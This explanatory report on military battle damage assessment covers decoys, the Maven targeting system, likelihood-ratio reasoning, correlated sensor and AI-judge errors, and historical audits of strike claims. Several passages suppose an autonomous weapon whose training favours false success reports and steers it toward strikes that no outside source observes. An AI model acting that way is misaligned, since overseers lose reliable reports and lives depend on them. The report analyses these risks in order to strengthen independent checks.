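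Even honest people can report only what they have access to. A guard at the gate can count lorries but can't tell whether a turbine shaft is bent. The few people who can may be under suspicion, since the security services often look for informers after an accurate strike. An agent may have to wait a week before it is safe to meet a handler, and translating the report may take another day. Human evidence is therefore most useful for questions that will still matter by then, such as whether a commander is dead or a factory has resumed production. It seldom arrives in time to help decide whether an aircraft already overhead should drop a second bomb.

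### Inspection on the ground

Unlike a distant sensor, a team at the site can turn the shaft by hand, open the switchgear, collect serial numbers and identify the dead. It can also find a bomb that went through the roof and failed to explode.

Getting inspectors to the site is the difficulty. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Bell, 2004) describes a fictional exercise in which a US Marine platoon flies in by helicopter to inspect a training camp after an air strike. The platoon takes two machine guns, an assault squad with rocket launchers, a two-man intelligence team, a camera team and a human intelligence team. Assessing this one strike therefore requires a combat mission in which more people could die. Armies can do this for a few targets, but for most they have to wait until they control the ground or the fighting ends.

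The evidence weakens with time because the people who hold the site can remove bodies, repair machines or tow away a wreck. Inspectors who arrive three months later may find an empty concrete pad, which could mean either that the radar was destroyed or that its crew drove it away. Inspectors also need to know which strike caused the damage they see. If they take the impact points from the drone's log, they may credit the drone with a crater that artillery made.

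### How the target shapes the evidence

Every source described so far depends on a scene that the enemy partly controls. A decoy leads the attacker to destroy something worthless. Concealment hides a real target or the repairs to it. Simulated damage makes a working target look ruined, so the attacker leaves it alone. Serbian forces used decoys and moved equipment at night in Kosovo in 1999, and their methods worked against people as well as cameras.

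Suppose the operators of the power station spread rubble on the turbine hall roof, paint a black hole beside it and burn tyres in the yard. A satellite and a reconnaissance aircraft both photograph what looks like a wrecked hall. Neither is connected to the drone, so its false report of success appears to have two independent confirmations. The errors agree without any coordination because the enemy wants the attacker to believe the station is out of action, and the drone's training may have favoured reports that it is.

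Other sources may expose faked damage. A painted hole has no depth, so its shadow doesn't move with the sun. Rubble spread on an intact roof would still change a radar image, but an infrared camera would show that the hall beneath stayed warm for days. Simple metal corners can also fool radar, because they return a strong echo and can look like vehicles. An assessor should therefore prefer sources that one deception would not fool all at once. The same paint fools two optical satellites even when their ownership, tasking and transmission are independent.

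Lost function is often harder to fake than physical damage, because the enemy may have to give up the function to fake its loss. To convince an observer watching a city's lights that the power is out, the operators would have to turn the lights off, giving the attacker the blackout it wanted for as long as they stay off. A radar crew that fakes damage by switching off its radar cannot guide missiles while it is off, but can switch it on again when the bombers return. A series of readings is therefore stronger evidence than a single one, and it should cover the hours when the enemy most needs the target to work.

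The enemy can also make a successful strike look like a failure. If the strike did wreck the turbines, the operators might patch the roof overnight and run a smoke generator beside the chimney, hoping that the attacker wastes more bombs. An outside source would then contradict the drone's accurate report. A headquarters that treats every disagreement as proof of a false self-report would wrongly reject the drone's report, so it should first consider whether the enemy could have staged what the outside source observed.

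### When one system selects targets and reviews damage

The interpretation link is harder to judge when the same software helps choose the target and assess the result. The main example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. It combines satellite images, drone video, intercepts and other data on one map, and uses AI to mark possible targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

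The public evidence about Maven's role in damage assessment varies in quality. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews and a visit to an exercise, reports that Maven can store battle-damage assessments, and that its workflow runs from analysts to commanders to firing units and back to analysts who examine the damage. At that time, people interpreted the result. CSIS adds, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, that a user can pick a target that the AI has detected, order the strike and watch its effects through surveillance feeds in the same interface.

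Reports of greater automation are less detailed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that after a strike the system can review damage assessment reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes, but he does not explain how. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists damage assessment among Maven's three core functions and states that this part is older than the language models Maven now uses. This article and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) should probably count as one source, because the article prints a diagram of the system from Forecast International, a market research firm, and both list the same three functions. *AI in Iran* calls its picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative". It also describes the third function as assessing "the possible strike's damage", which could mean predicting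 damage before a strike.

*Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, says that tools like Maven already support the assessment stage of air operations, and that language models and AI agents could further speed up damage assessments and mission reports. Together, the sources establish that Maven stores assessments, displays the evidence for them and supports the people who make them, but not that it decides by itself whether a target is destroyed or that it orders a second strike. Generating a new target list is not ordering an attack either, since Pentagon policy still requires people to select the targets.

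Software that only reads an analyst's damage report and updates the target list would affect independence differently from software that interprets images, because the analyst has already done the interpreting. But an error in the report then spreads quickly. Once the list shows the power station as destroyed, staff may cancel the next satellite request for it, so the picture that would have exposed the error is never taken.

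If the software interprets the images itself, the main danger is that the same mistake affects both the choice of target and the damage check. Automatic damage detection is an established field, and Knight (2022) collected research on it for a US defence information centre in *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a grain lorry as a missile launcher before the strike. If the same model is used to assess the wreck, it may classify it as a destroyed launcher. In one case that Probasco describes, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and its developers improved it. Until someone notices such a fault, snow or haze could spoil both the target selection and the check on it. This can happen without any tampering, even if the satellite that took the second picture is entirely separate from the weapon.

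Human review reduces this risk, and CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels. How much it helps depends on how much time analysts have and what they see first. If twenty people on twelve-hour shifts had to assess 1,000 strikes in a day, each strike would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. If the wreck is already boxed and labeled "launcher" when an analyst opens the image, the label is easier to accept than to overturn. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned in Klare's article that people may rely too much on the system. The public record gives little reason to trust it without checks. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

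Consolidation makes shared mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The older arrangement was slow, and people made errors copying data between systems. But two offices with different software could disagree, and a disagreement can alert someone to a mistake. The operational record is also moving onto Maven. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes one such addition.

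The American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how an assessment could repeat a targeting error if both relied on the same record. The attack killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. Local people knew it was a school, but American target data still listed it as military. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. Whether or not it did, an analyst who took the building's identity from the same database could have studied a perfect satellite image and still recorded that the strike had destroyed the correct target.

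The independence of the interpretation depends on how a headquarters sets up the software. Maven is separate from the drone, so an analyst can use it to view a satellite image without the drone's influence, provided the drone's report does not appear beside the image. To check the choice of target independently, the headquarters also needs an analyst or a model that did not help make that choice, and information about the site from another database. The analyst should record a first judgement before seeing the target label or the strike report, and the system should keep that judgement even if someone later changes the assessment.

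A headquarters can measure how much a report of a successful strike influences its analysts. It takes 200 satellite images of intact buildings, attaches such a report to 100 of them at random, and asks analysts to assess them all. If they call 4 of the images without a report "destroyed" and 15 of the images with one, the reports account for roughly 11 of the 15 errors. The trial should also include images of destroyed buildings, because an analyst who learns that every building is intact will call everything intact. The headquarters can run the same trial on the software, with and without the target label.

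## How much a second source adds

A source that the weapon cannot influence may still add little to what an assessor already knows. Its value depends on how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong about the same strikes as the other sources. An assessor can quantify both. The following example returns to the strike on the power station's turbines and uses only invented rates.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

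Suppose staff put the chance that the weapon wrecked the turbines at 60 percent before any report arrives. The odds are the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not, or 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the weapon wrecked the turbines divided by its probability if the weapon did not.

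Take an honest weapon that reports success after 95 percent of its real kills and, because of smoke and near misses, after 20 percent of its failures. A success report from it has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The odds become

1.5 × 4.75 = 7.125,

and dividing 7.125 by 8.125 turns them back into a chance of 88 percent. That is PROBABLE. CONFIRMED begins at 95 percent, or odds of 19, so an assessor who starts from 1.5 needs evidence with a ratio of at least 12.7.

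If a weapon always reports success, its report is as likely after a failure as after a kill, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 60 percent. Sharp, dramatic video from the weapon doesn't raise the chance either, because equally dramatic video would have arrived if the bomb had missed.

Even occasional fakes limit what a good picture can add. If a weapon sends convincing false video after 10 percent of its failures, its video can multiply the odds of success by at most 1 / 0.10 = 10, however good the camera. That is too little to raise the assessment from 60 percent to CONFIRMED. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, shows the effect with a person who draws a ball from a box, rolls a die and reports the true colour unless the die shows six. Seeing a white ball directly would multiply the odds on one of the boxes by about 13. This person's report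 of a white ball multiplies them by only about 4, so it takes two such reports to match seeing the ball directly.

Next, people use map coordinates to fly a separate drone, drone A, over the station. It detects the damage after 80 percent of real kills and wrongly reports damage after 5 percent of failures. A damage report from drone A therefore has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which raises the odds to 24 and the chance of a real kill to 96 percent. That is enough for drone A alone to support CONFIRMED. Drone A misses more real kills than the honest weapon does, but its success report is stronger evidence because it mistakes failures for kills much less often.

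If drone A sees no damage, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. That exactly cancels a success report from the honest weapon and puts the chance back at 60 percent. The commander must then choose whether to look again or drop another bomb. In *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)*, Jacobs and Gaver (1997) studied this kind of problem, in which a unit fires, takes a look that can be wrong, and decides whether to fire again.

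### When two drones agree

Suppose a second drone of the same type, drone B, also reports wrecked turbines. If its errors are independent of drone A's, the ratios multiply:

16 × 16 = 256.

The odds rise to 384 to 1 and the chance to about 99.7 percent. Independence means that when a strike fails, a mistake by drone A does not make a mistake by drone B more likely. Both would then be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of failed strikes, or one in 400.

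But suppose rubble and burning tyres on an intact roof fool both drones after 4 percent of failures. Each drone is still wrong after 5 percent of failures, so its individual record looks the same as before. The two now agree on a false report after 4 percent of failures instead of 0.25 percent. They still agree on a real kill 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 percent of the time, so the ratio for their agreement is

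0.64 / 0.04 = 16.

Once drone A has reported a wreck, drone B agrees 80 percent of the time, whether or not the wreck is real. It agrees with false reports that often because four of every five of drone A's mistakes come from the scene that both drones see. Drone B's answer, whether yes or no, therefore adds nothing to drone A's report.

More drones of the same type can even weaken the case:

| Drones, all reporting a wreck | Chance of destruction, independent errors | Chance if one scene fools all of them after 4 percent of failures |
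|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 96% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 95% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80% |

The right-hand column falls because each drone misses one real kill in five. Ten drones would all report a real wreck only 11 percent of the time, whereas the faked scene produces ten matching reports whenever it occurs. The fall depends on the drones missing real kills independently. If a wreck visible to one drone is visible to all, unanimous reports no longer count against a real kill. Even then, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.04 = 25, so the chance can't exceed 97.4 percent, however many drones report.

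*Too good to be true* (2016) finds the same pattern in police line-ups. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased towards the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten who agree provide less evidence than three. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, unanimous witnesses can never raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent.

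### Count causes of error, not sources

An assessor should therefore ask how many separate things would have to go wrong for all the reports to be false. Rubble on an intact roof is enough to make the reports from drones A and B false, but not the report from an infrared camera.

A poor sensor of a different kind can therefore be more useful than a second good one. Suppose the infrared camera indicates a shutdown after 70 percent of real kills and 14 percent of failures, and its errors are unrelated to drone A's. Its ratio is only 5, but combined with drone A's it gives 16 × 5 = 80, which raises the chance of a real kill to 99.2 percent, whereas adding drone B left it at 96 percent.

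After the 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, NATO investigators required at least one source besides the pilot's report before they confirmed a strike, and 55 percent of the confirmed strikes had exactly one such source, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000). Cockpit video could be that source, according to The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*. Video corrects a pilot's faulty memory, but a convincing decoy can look real both to the pilot and on video. The investigators found nine decoys among 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

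Software can introduce a shared cause of error even when the sensors are different. Researchers have measured this with language models that act as judges of other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used five models, each prompted in two ways, as ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

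10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

If the average correlation stayed the same, adding judges could not raise that number above 1 / 0.206, or about 4.9. The number describes how much information the judges share, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Better models still shared errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a similar result by Kohli, who found that nine leading models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

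The evidence is mixed on whether buying from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors. On their main test, Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three from Google. These experiments used text, so their figures do not carry over to software that classifies images of bomb damage, but they make it unsafe to assume that two image classifiers fail independently just because different companies made them.

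Hossain and colleagues also found that more variety doesn't always make a panel more accurate. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote of just three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time. A headquarters should therefore combine its sources using likelihood ratios instead of a vote, because a weak source then moves the odds only a little and can't outvote a strong one.

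Staff could try to measure shared errors from past strikes, but comparing sources in pairs wouldn't show how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose three drones each wrongly report success after 5 percent of failed strikes, and any two of them do so together after 1 percent. Those figures would be the same whether one kind of decoy fooled all three drones after 1 percent of failures, or each pair had its own weakness and nothing ever fooled all three. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* credits Chen (2026) with a general proof that correlations between pairs cannot reveal how often every source is wrong at once.

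The other difficulty is finding enough confirmed failures. The scene that fools both drones occurs after 4 percent of failures, so staff who examined 20 would have a 44 percent chance of never seeing it. Each drone's own error rate would also be uncertain. One mistake in 20 suggests a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be 25 percent. Drone A's ratio would then be 3.2 instead of 16, and its report of success would support an 83 percent probability that the strike succeeded, instead of 96 percent.

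Militaries have not always kept the records that would help estimate how much a second source adds. Franzen (1999), in *A Bayesian Decision Model for Battle Damage Assessment*, interviewed targeting specialists and found that imagery was critically important to their assessments but they generally did not retain the information. He proposed a model that updates its probabilities using data from real operations. Until a headquarters has such records, it has to reason about causes, because it will have too little data to reveal the rare ones.

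### One report that arrives twice

Counting a single report twice can change the label. An honest weapon's success report raises the chance to 88 percent. If the same report also reaches the analyst in an ally's daily summary, and the analyst mistakes it for a second source, the odds become 1.5 × 4.75 × 4.75 = 33.8, or 97 percent. The assessment then moves from PROBABLE to CONFIRMED without any new evidence.

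Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Virtually all of their information came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into the failure, also criticises the president's daily intelligence briefing, because frequent items on one topic gave an impression of confirmation "even when the reports all come from the same source".

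Engineers who combine data from many sensors call this double counting, or rumour propagation. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, works through a case in which two estimators start from the same data and take turns sending each other their estimates. Suppose two headquarters do this with the weapon's figure for the impact point, which has a typical error of 100 metres. If each treats every message as new evidence, the calculated variance (the square of the typical error) falls to a half, a third, a fifth, an eighth and then a thirteenth of its original value. After five messages, one staff calculates a typical error of about 28 metres and the other about 35. If they continue, both calculated errors shrink towards zero, although neither staff has made a new observation.

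*Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) labels the formula that multiplies neighbours' beliefs as if they were independent "WRONG!" According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), the exact remedy requires tracking the pedigree of every piece of information so that what two parties share is counted only once.

Suppose two offices each hold the honest weapon's report and each has its own weak clue with a ratio of 1.5. Each office's file then has a ratio of 4.75 × 1.5 = 7.125. Multiplying the two files' ratios gives 50.8 and a chance of 98.7 percent, but this counts the weapon's report twice. Dividing once by 4.75 removes the duplicate and leaves a ratio of 10.7 and a chance of 94.1 percent, which is still PROBABLE.

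That division is possible only if the files record where their contents came from. If they don't, the analyst can use covariance intersection, a cautious method that takes a weighted average of two estimates' information instead of adding it. A rough equivalent for likelihood ratios is the geometric average, which for the two office files is 7.125 and gives a probability of 91 percent. If the errors of drones A and B were independent, this averaging would understate their combined evidence, giving a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 256. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, show that analysts can recover some of this loss if they know which parts of the data are independent.

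A weapon's past reports can also affect the calculation through the starting odds. The drone in the earlier example reported an 81 percent success rate, which false reports had inflated from the true 60 percent. Staff who start from the reported rate begin with odds of 4.26. If they also use an honest weapon's ratio of 4.75, which gives the drone's new report too much weight, they arrive at 95 percent and write CONFIRMED, although only 70 percent of the drone's success reports are true.

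Repeated reports can inflate a campaign's total as well as an analyst's confidence. In Kosovo, NATO's investigators attributed 19 of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns to duplicate reporting. Critics disputed the investigators' own total in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, writing that the team had made a case for only 77 tanks, then reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes from multiple hits to separate kills. Giving each target a number and filing every report under it would make both kinds of error easier to find.

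### When missing pictures are evidence

The usual way to handle a missing reading is to ignore it and rely on the others. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that assesses wounded people from several inputs and, if one fails, averages over the values it might have had. This is reasonable if the input is equally likely to fail whatever the casualty's condition, because the missing reading then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

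A weapon that controls its own camera may not meet that condition. Suppose its video is missing after 10 percent of kills and 40 percent of failures. Missing video then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, which lowers the odds of a kill from 1.5 to 0.375 and the probability from 60 percent to 27 percent. An estimated damage assessment based only on the weapon's reliability would leave the probability at 60 percent, because it treats missing video as unrelated to the outcome.

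The problem is harder to see if the weapon can choose targets that nobody else can observe. Suppose developers reward it for every reported success unless an outside source contradicts the report. In open country, where outside drones catch every false claim, it receives rewards only for the 60 targets in 100 that it destroys. Under thick cloud, it can receive 100 rewards by reporting success every time. Training would then favour targets under cloud, even if the software contained nothing resembling a plan to avoid inspection.

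If the weapon has some control over which strikes go unobserved, the observed strikes are a poor guide to the rest. Suppose outside sources observed 50 of 100 strikes and found 30 targets destroyed. Those observations establish only that the weapon destroyed between 30 and 80 targets. An estimate of 60 would assume that the unobserved strikes had the same 60 percent success rate. Checking a random sample of strikes helps only if the checkers can observe the strikes selected.

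Staff can look for this by comparing where the weapon strikes with where its targets are. If 20 percent of the known targets are under cloud but 45 percent of the strikes are, something is making the weapon strike there more often. The cause may be innocent, since the enemy also has reasons to move when nobody can see. The Independent reported that, according to NATO, Serbian forces in Kosovo could move freely under cloud, so a weapon searching for vehicles there would have found more of them in bad weather.

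Assessors can also read too much into a gap. The WMD Commission found that some analysts of Iraq's weapons programmes treated contradictory information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding them, so almost nothing could disprove their theory. An assessor who suspects a weapon of tampering could similarly take missing video as proof that the strike failed and clear video as proof of a fake. To avoid this, staff should set the ratio for a gap before the strike, using past missions whose results were established independently of the weapon. If video was missing equally often after kills and failures on those missions, the ratio is 1, and the gap should not count against the weapon.

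## What outside checks found when they tested strike claims

Investigators have checked strike claims against other evidence in a few campaigns, beginning with British night bombing in 1941. These checks mostly tested claims by human crews and their commanders, so they show how wrong strike claims can be even when no software has learned to favour success.

### British night bombing, 1941

In mid-1941 the Royal Air Force relied mainly on crews' reports after landing to learn what its night bombers had hit. A plan issued on 9 July assumed that crews attacking railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, would miss by an average of 600 yards in moonlight. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had doubts and initiated a check. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, compared the crews' claims with photographs taken from the bombers.

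The Butt Report, dated 18 August 1941, drew on 633 photographs from more than 500 flights in June and July. Butt identified the ground in each photograph and checked whether it lay within five miles of the target the crew reported attacking. Only one aircraft in three had come that close. The proportion was two in three over French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen with no moon.

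Five miles was a generous standard. A circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so a crew could pass the test and still drop its bombs on farmland. The figures also left out aircraft that never claimed to have attacked. Counting every bomber that set out reduced the proportions by another third.

These cameras flew on the aircraft whose claims they tested, but they still provided an outside check because the crew did not control the evidence. The bomb release triggered the camera, so the crew did not choose the picture, and someone outside the air force interpreted it. For a camera on an autonomous drone to provide the same check, the drone's software must not choose or interpret the pictures.

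Squadron commanders decided which crews carried cameras, so the air force did control one part of the evidence. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby of Bomber Command suggested that commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would make the results look too bad. Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought they chose their best crews, which would make the results look too good. Saundby also objected that the weather had been unusually poor and that the photographs covered only about a tenth of the flights. Nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing, and Butt could compare those only with the position the navigator had calculated at the time.

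These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion. Even if the true share of crews within five miles was twice what Butt found, a third of those who claimed an attack were still more than five miles away. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, thought the figures might be "wide of the mark" but agreed that navigation needed urgent work. The correction also led Bomber Command to attack whole towns, since crews could not find railway yards at night.

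### Iraqi tanks, 1991

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began bombing the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. Commanders hoped to destroy roughly half of Iraq's ground equipment before sending in troops, so the damage estimate affected the date of the ground attack. Two days before that attack began, the CIA estimated that bombing had destroyed 10 to 15 percent of Iraq's tanks and artillery in Kuwait, while the Pentagon reported 35 percent. Intelligence sources attributed the gap to different tools and philosophies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *CIA's Iraqi Damage Estimate Is Lower*.

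During the Gulf War, the American headquarters, Central Command, relied partly on pilots' claims. The A-10 attack aircraft carried no gun camera, so Army intelligence officers at first accepted 75 percent of the kills its pilots claimed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways* recounts that CIA officials with satellite photographs objected, and that by the end of the war the official tallies included only a third. A flat discount can make the total more accurate, but it cannot identify the false claims. If pilots claim 30 tanks and the staff credit 10, planners still do not know which 10 to take off the target list.

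The Army had the job of assessing the damage because its soldiers would have to fight whatever survived. That gave it a good reason not to exaggerate, but it had no established method. "There simply was - and is - no book, no doctrine," a House Armed Services Committee report concluded, as quoted in the Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993).

The committee tested the claims for three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops. Before the ground war, Central Command estimated that air attacks had destroyed 388 of their tanks. Postwar analysis of photographs from U-2 reconnaissance aircraft showed that this estimate was 100 to 134 percent too high, which means the real number was between about 166 and 194.

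A larger CIA study from 1993, however, credited air attacks with 1,135 of the 2,665 tanks in twelve divisions, or 43 percent. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reports that CIA analysts used aerial photographs to find vehicles that had stayed in their positions from the bombing campaign instead of moving to the areas where the ground fighting took place.

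That is far above the CIA's wartime estimate. The two figures cover different forces, but the wartime analysts probably missed many kills, since a guided weapon may leave only a small entry hole in a tank. The later method tends to count too many, because tanks that had broken down or been abandoned also stayed where they were. The study put losses at 13 to 30 percent in the three Republican Guard divisions and an average of 48 percent in the nine regular ones. The Pentagon's overall figure of 35 percent therefore looks reasonable, although Central Command had overstated the losses of the Republican Guard, the troops it had most reason to fear, by at least a factor of two.

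Army specialists inspected 163 tanks on the ground that the Iraqis had left behind. Of these, 78 were intact or had been blown up by the Iraqis themselves, and the other 85 had taken 145 hits. Only 28 of the hits, or 19 percent, came from aircraft. (GAO prints 17 percent, which matches 28 divided by the 163 tanks.) The specialists examined the tanks they could find, so the sample cannot establish a rate for the whole Iraqi army.

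Defense.info's *The Fog of War Never Lifts* defends Central Command, arguing that the intelligence analysts were wrong because Iraq lost 3,700 of its 4,280 main battle tanks. But that total combines losses from air attacks and the ground war, so it can't be used to check a claim about what bombing had achieved beforehand. A summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the air campaign with 1,688 tanks before the ground battle, less than half of the 3,700.

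### Hit rates and the records behind them

GAO also checked the claim that the F-117, a stealth bomber, had hit its targets with 80 percent of its bombs. The Defense Department had given Congress that figure, and the manufacturer, Lockheed, used it too. GAO's auditors had no new pictures of the targets. They went through the F-117 wing's own database of its strikes and looked for evidence behind each of the 1,677 reported hits.

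For 360 of the hits, the database gave a distance by which the bomb had missed its aim point. There was no video for 96 hits, and 69 had faulty video or video that did not show the impact. Remarks beside 49 hits contradicted the claim of a hit, for instance by noting that the bomb was a dud or had struck the wrong bunker. Some hits had more than one of these problems. In all, 535 of the hits, or 32 percent, lacked supporting video or conflicted with other data.

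GAO concluded that the hit rate was between 55 and 80 percent. The lower figure excludes all 535 doubtful hits, although many of those bombs must have hit their targets. Half of the hits with a recorded miss distance landed within five metres of the aim point, and the farthest landed 164.5 metres away.

Much of the disagreement came from a change in what counted as a hit. In peacetime training, the wing had treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error and a bomb without video as a miss. During the war it counted a bomb as a hit if it had probably harmed the enemy, even if it missed its assigned bunker and struck the one next door. This was partly reasonable, since a large bomb that lands four feet from a radar will still wreck it. But Lockheed advertised the result as "80 percent direct hits", which readers would naturally take to mean hits on the assigned targets.

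An audit of this kind can show that a claim lacks support, but not where the bomb fell. It also depends on old records. GAO could not verify the hits comprehensively because some videos were missing or mislabeled and the wing had reused some tapes during the campaign.

The Defense Department accepted that the review corrected an exaggerated figure, but called the remaining accuracy a "quantum leap". *GAO Launches a Dud*, published in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked GAO's earlier summary for suggesting that stealthy aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. How the systems compared is a separate question from whether there was evidence for the hits. GAO itself allowed that the F-117 may have been the most accurate aircraft of the war.

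Headquarters could also fail to use accurate evidence from the striking aircraft. At Tallil airfield, video showed that the third and fourth bombs dropped on one bunker had done the required damage. Headquarters either did not have this information, did not use it or misunderstood it, and crews attacked the bunker twice more, dropping three more bombs.

### Which weapon did the damage

Shortly after the war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that 85 percent of the Tomahawks, cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, had hit their intended targets. They had assumed that a Tomahawk caused all the damage at its aim point, even when other American weapons had also been aimed there.

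The Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later studied the damage imagery missile by missile. They found that about as many Tomahawks had failed to arrive as had hit. The public version of GAO's review omits the percentages, but if those two numbers were about equal, and other missiles arrived but landed too far away, hits cannot have been much more than half.

Even that count was generous, because it included a missile that landed in the dirt and scattered a few fragments over its target. It excluded 30 missiles set to burst in the air, since analysts could not judge their effects from imagery. The current American rule that treats an airburst without supporting evidence as only POSSIBLE addresses the same difficulty.

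Success claims for defensive weapons had similar problems. *Time*'s "Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?" reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, credited the Patriot missile with 33 interceptions in 33 attempts against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army later lowered its claimed success rate from more than 80 percent to 70 percent in Saudi Arabia, and from 50 to 40 percent in Israel. An analyst from the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that the Army's own data would support only one warhead kill.

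### Kosovo, 1999

When NATO's air campaign against Serbian forces in Kosovo ended in June 1999, the alliance believed it had destroyed more than 120 tanks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* recounts that the first cumulative assessment came at a Pentagon press conference on 10 June. General Wesley Clark, NATO's military commander, then sent a team to inspect the ground and presented its results to the alliance on 15 September, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

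The team had 35 experts, who visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. They also went through the pilots' reports, which claimed hits on 1,955 missions of about 3,000, according to CBS News (1999). The Independent gives the result for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces that look much like tanks from the air:

| Result | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 |
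| Hit accepted on evidence from multiple sources | 67 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Duplicate reports | 19 |
| Decoys | 9 |

NATO added the first two rows, 26 wrecks and 67 other strikes, and announced 93 hits. Critics counted only the 26 wrecks, or fewer. *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that an earlier, unpublished survey had found only 14 destroyed tanks. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* replied that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which pilots would have reported as tanks. The two sides therefore largely agreed about the wrecks but disagreed about the 67 strikes that had left none.

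General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that armies clear up the battlefield after an attack. Serbian troops had weeks to tow damaged vehicles away for repair or spare parts, so an empty site did not prove a miss, though it was still some evidence of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Serbs removed 60 percent of the vehicles NATO hit and that every vehicle it missed drove away. An empty site then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 1 = 0.60, which lowers an even chance of a hit to 38 percent.

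NATO hit between 93 vehicles, if all 60 unconfirmed strikes missed, and 153, if they all hit. The original claim of more than 120 falls within that range, so the survey did not prove it false, but it did show that NATO had announced the figure without enough evidence.

Decoys account for some of the confusion. A second article in The Independent describes fake tanks made of black logs on old lorry wheels, and a fake bridge of polyethylene sheeting, 300 metres from a real one, that NATO "destroyed" many times. The Serbs had built these decoys to be bombed, so pilots could honestly report that they had hit what they aimed at.

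### Iran, June 2025

Within days of the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, assessors disagreed about the damage. President Trump claimed the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted him, reportedly estimating that the attack had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months. The day after the leak, CIA Director John Ratcliffe cited new intelligence that several key facilities had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years.

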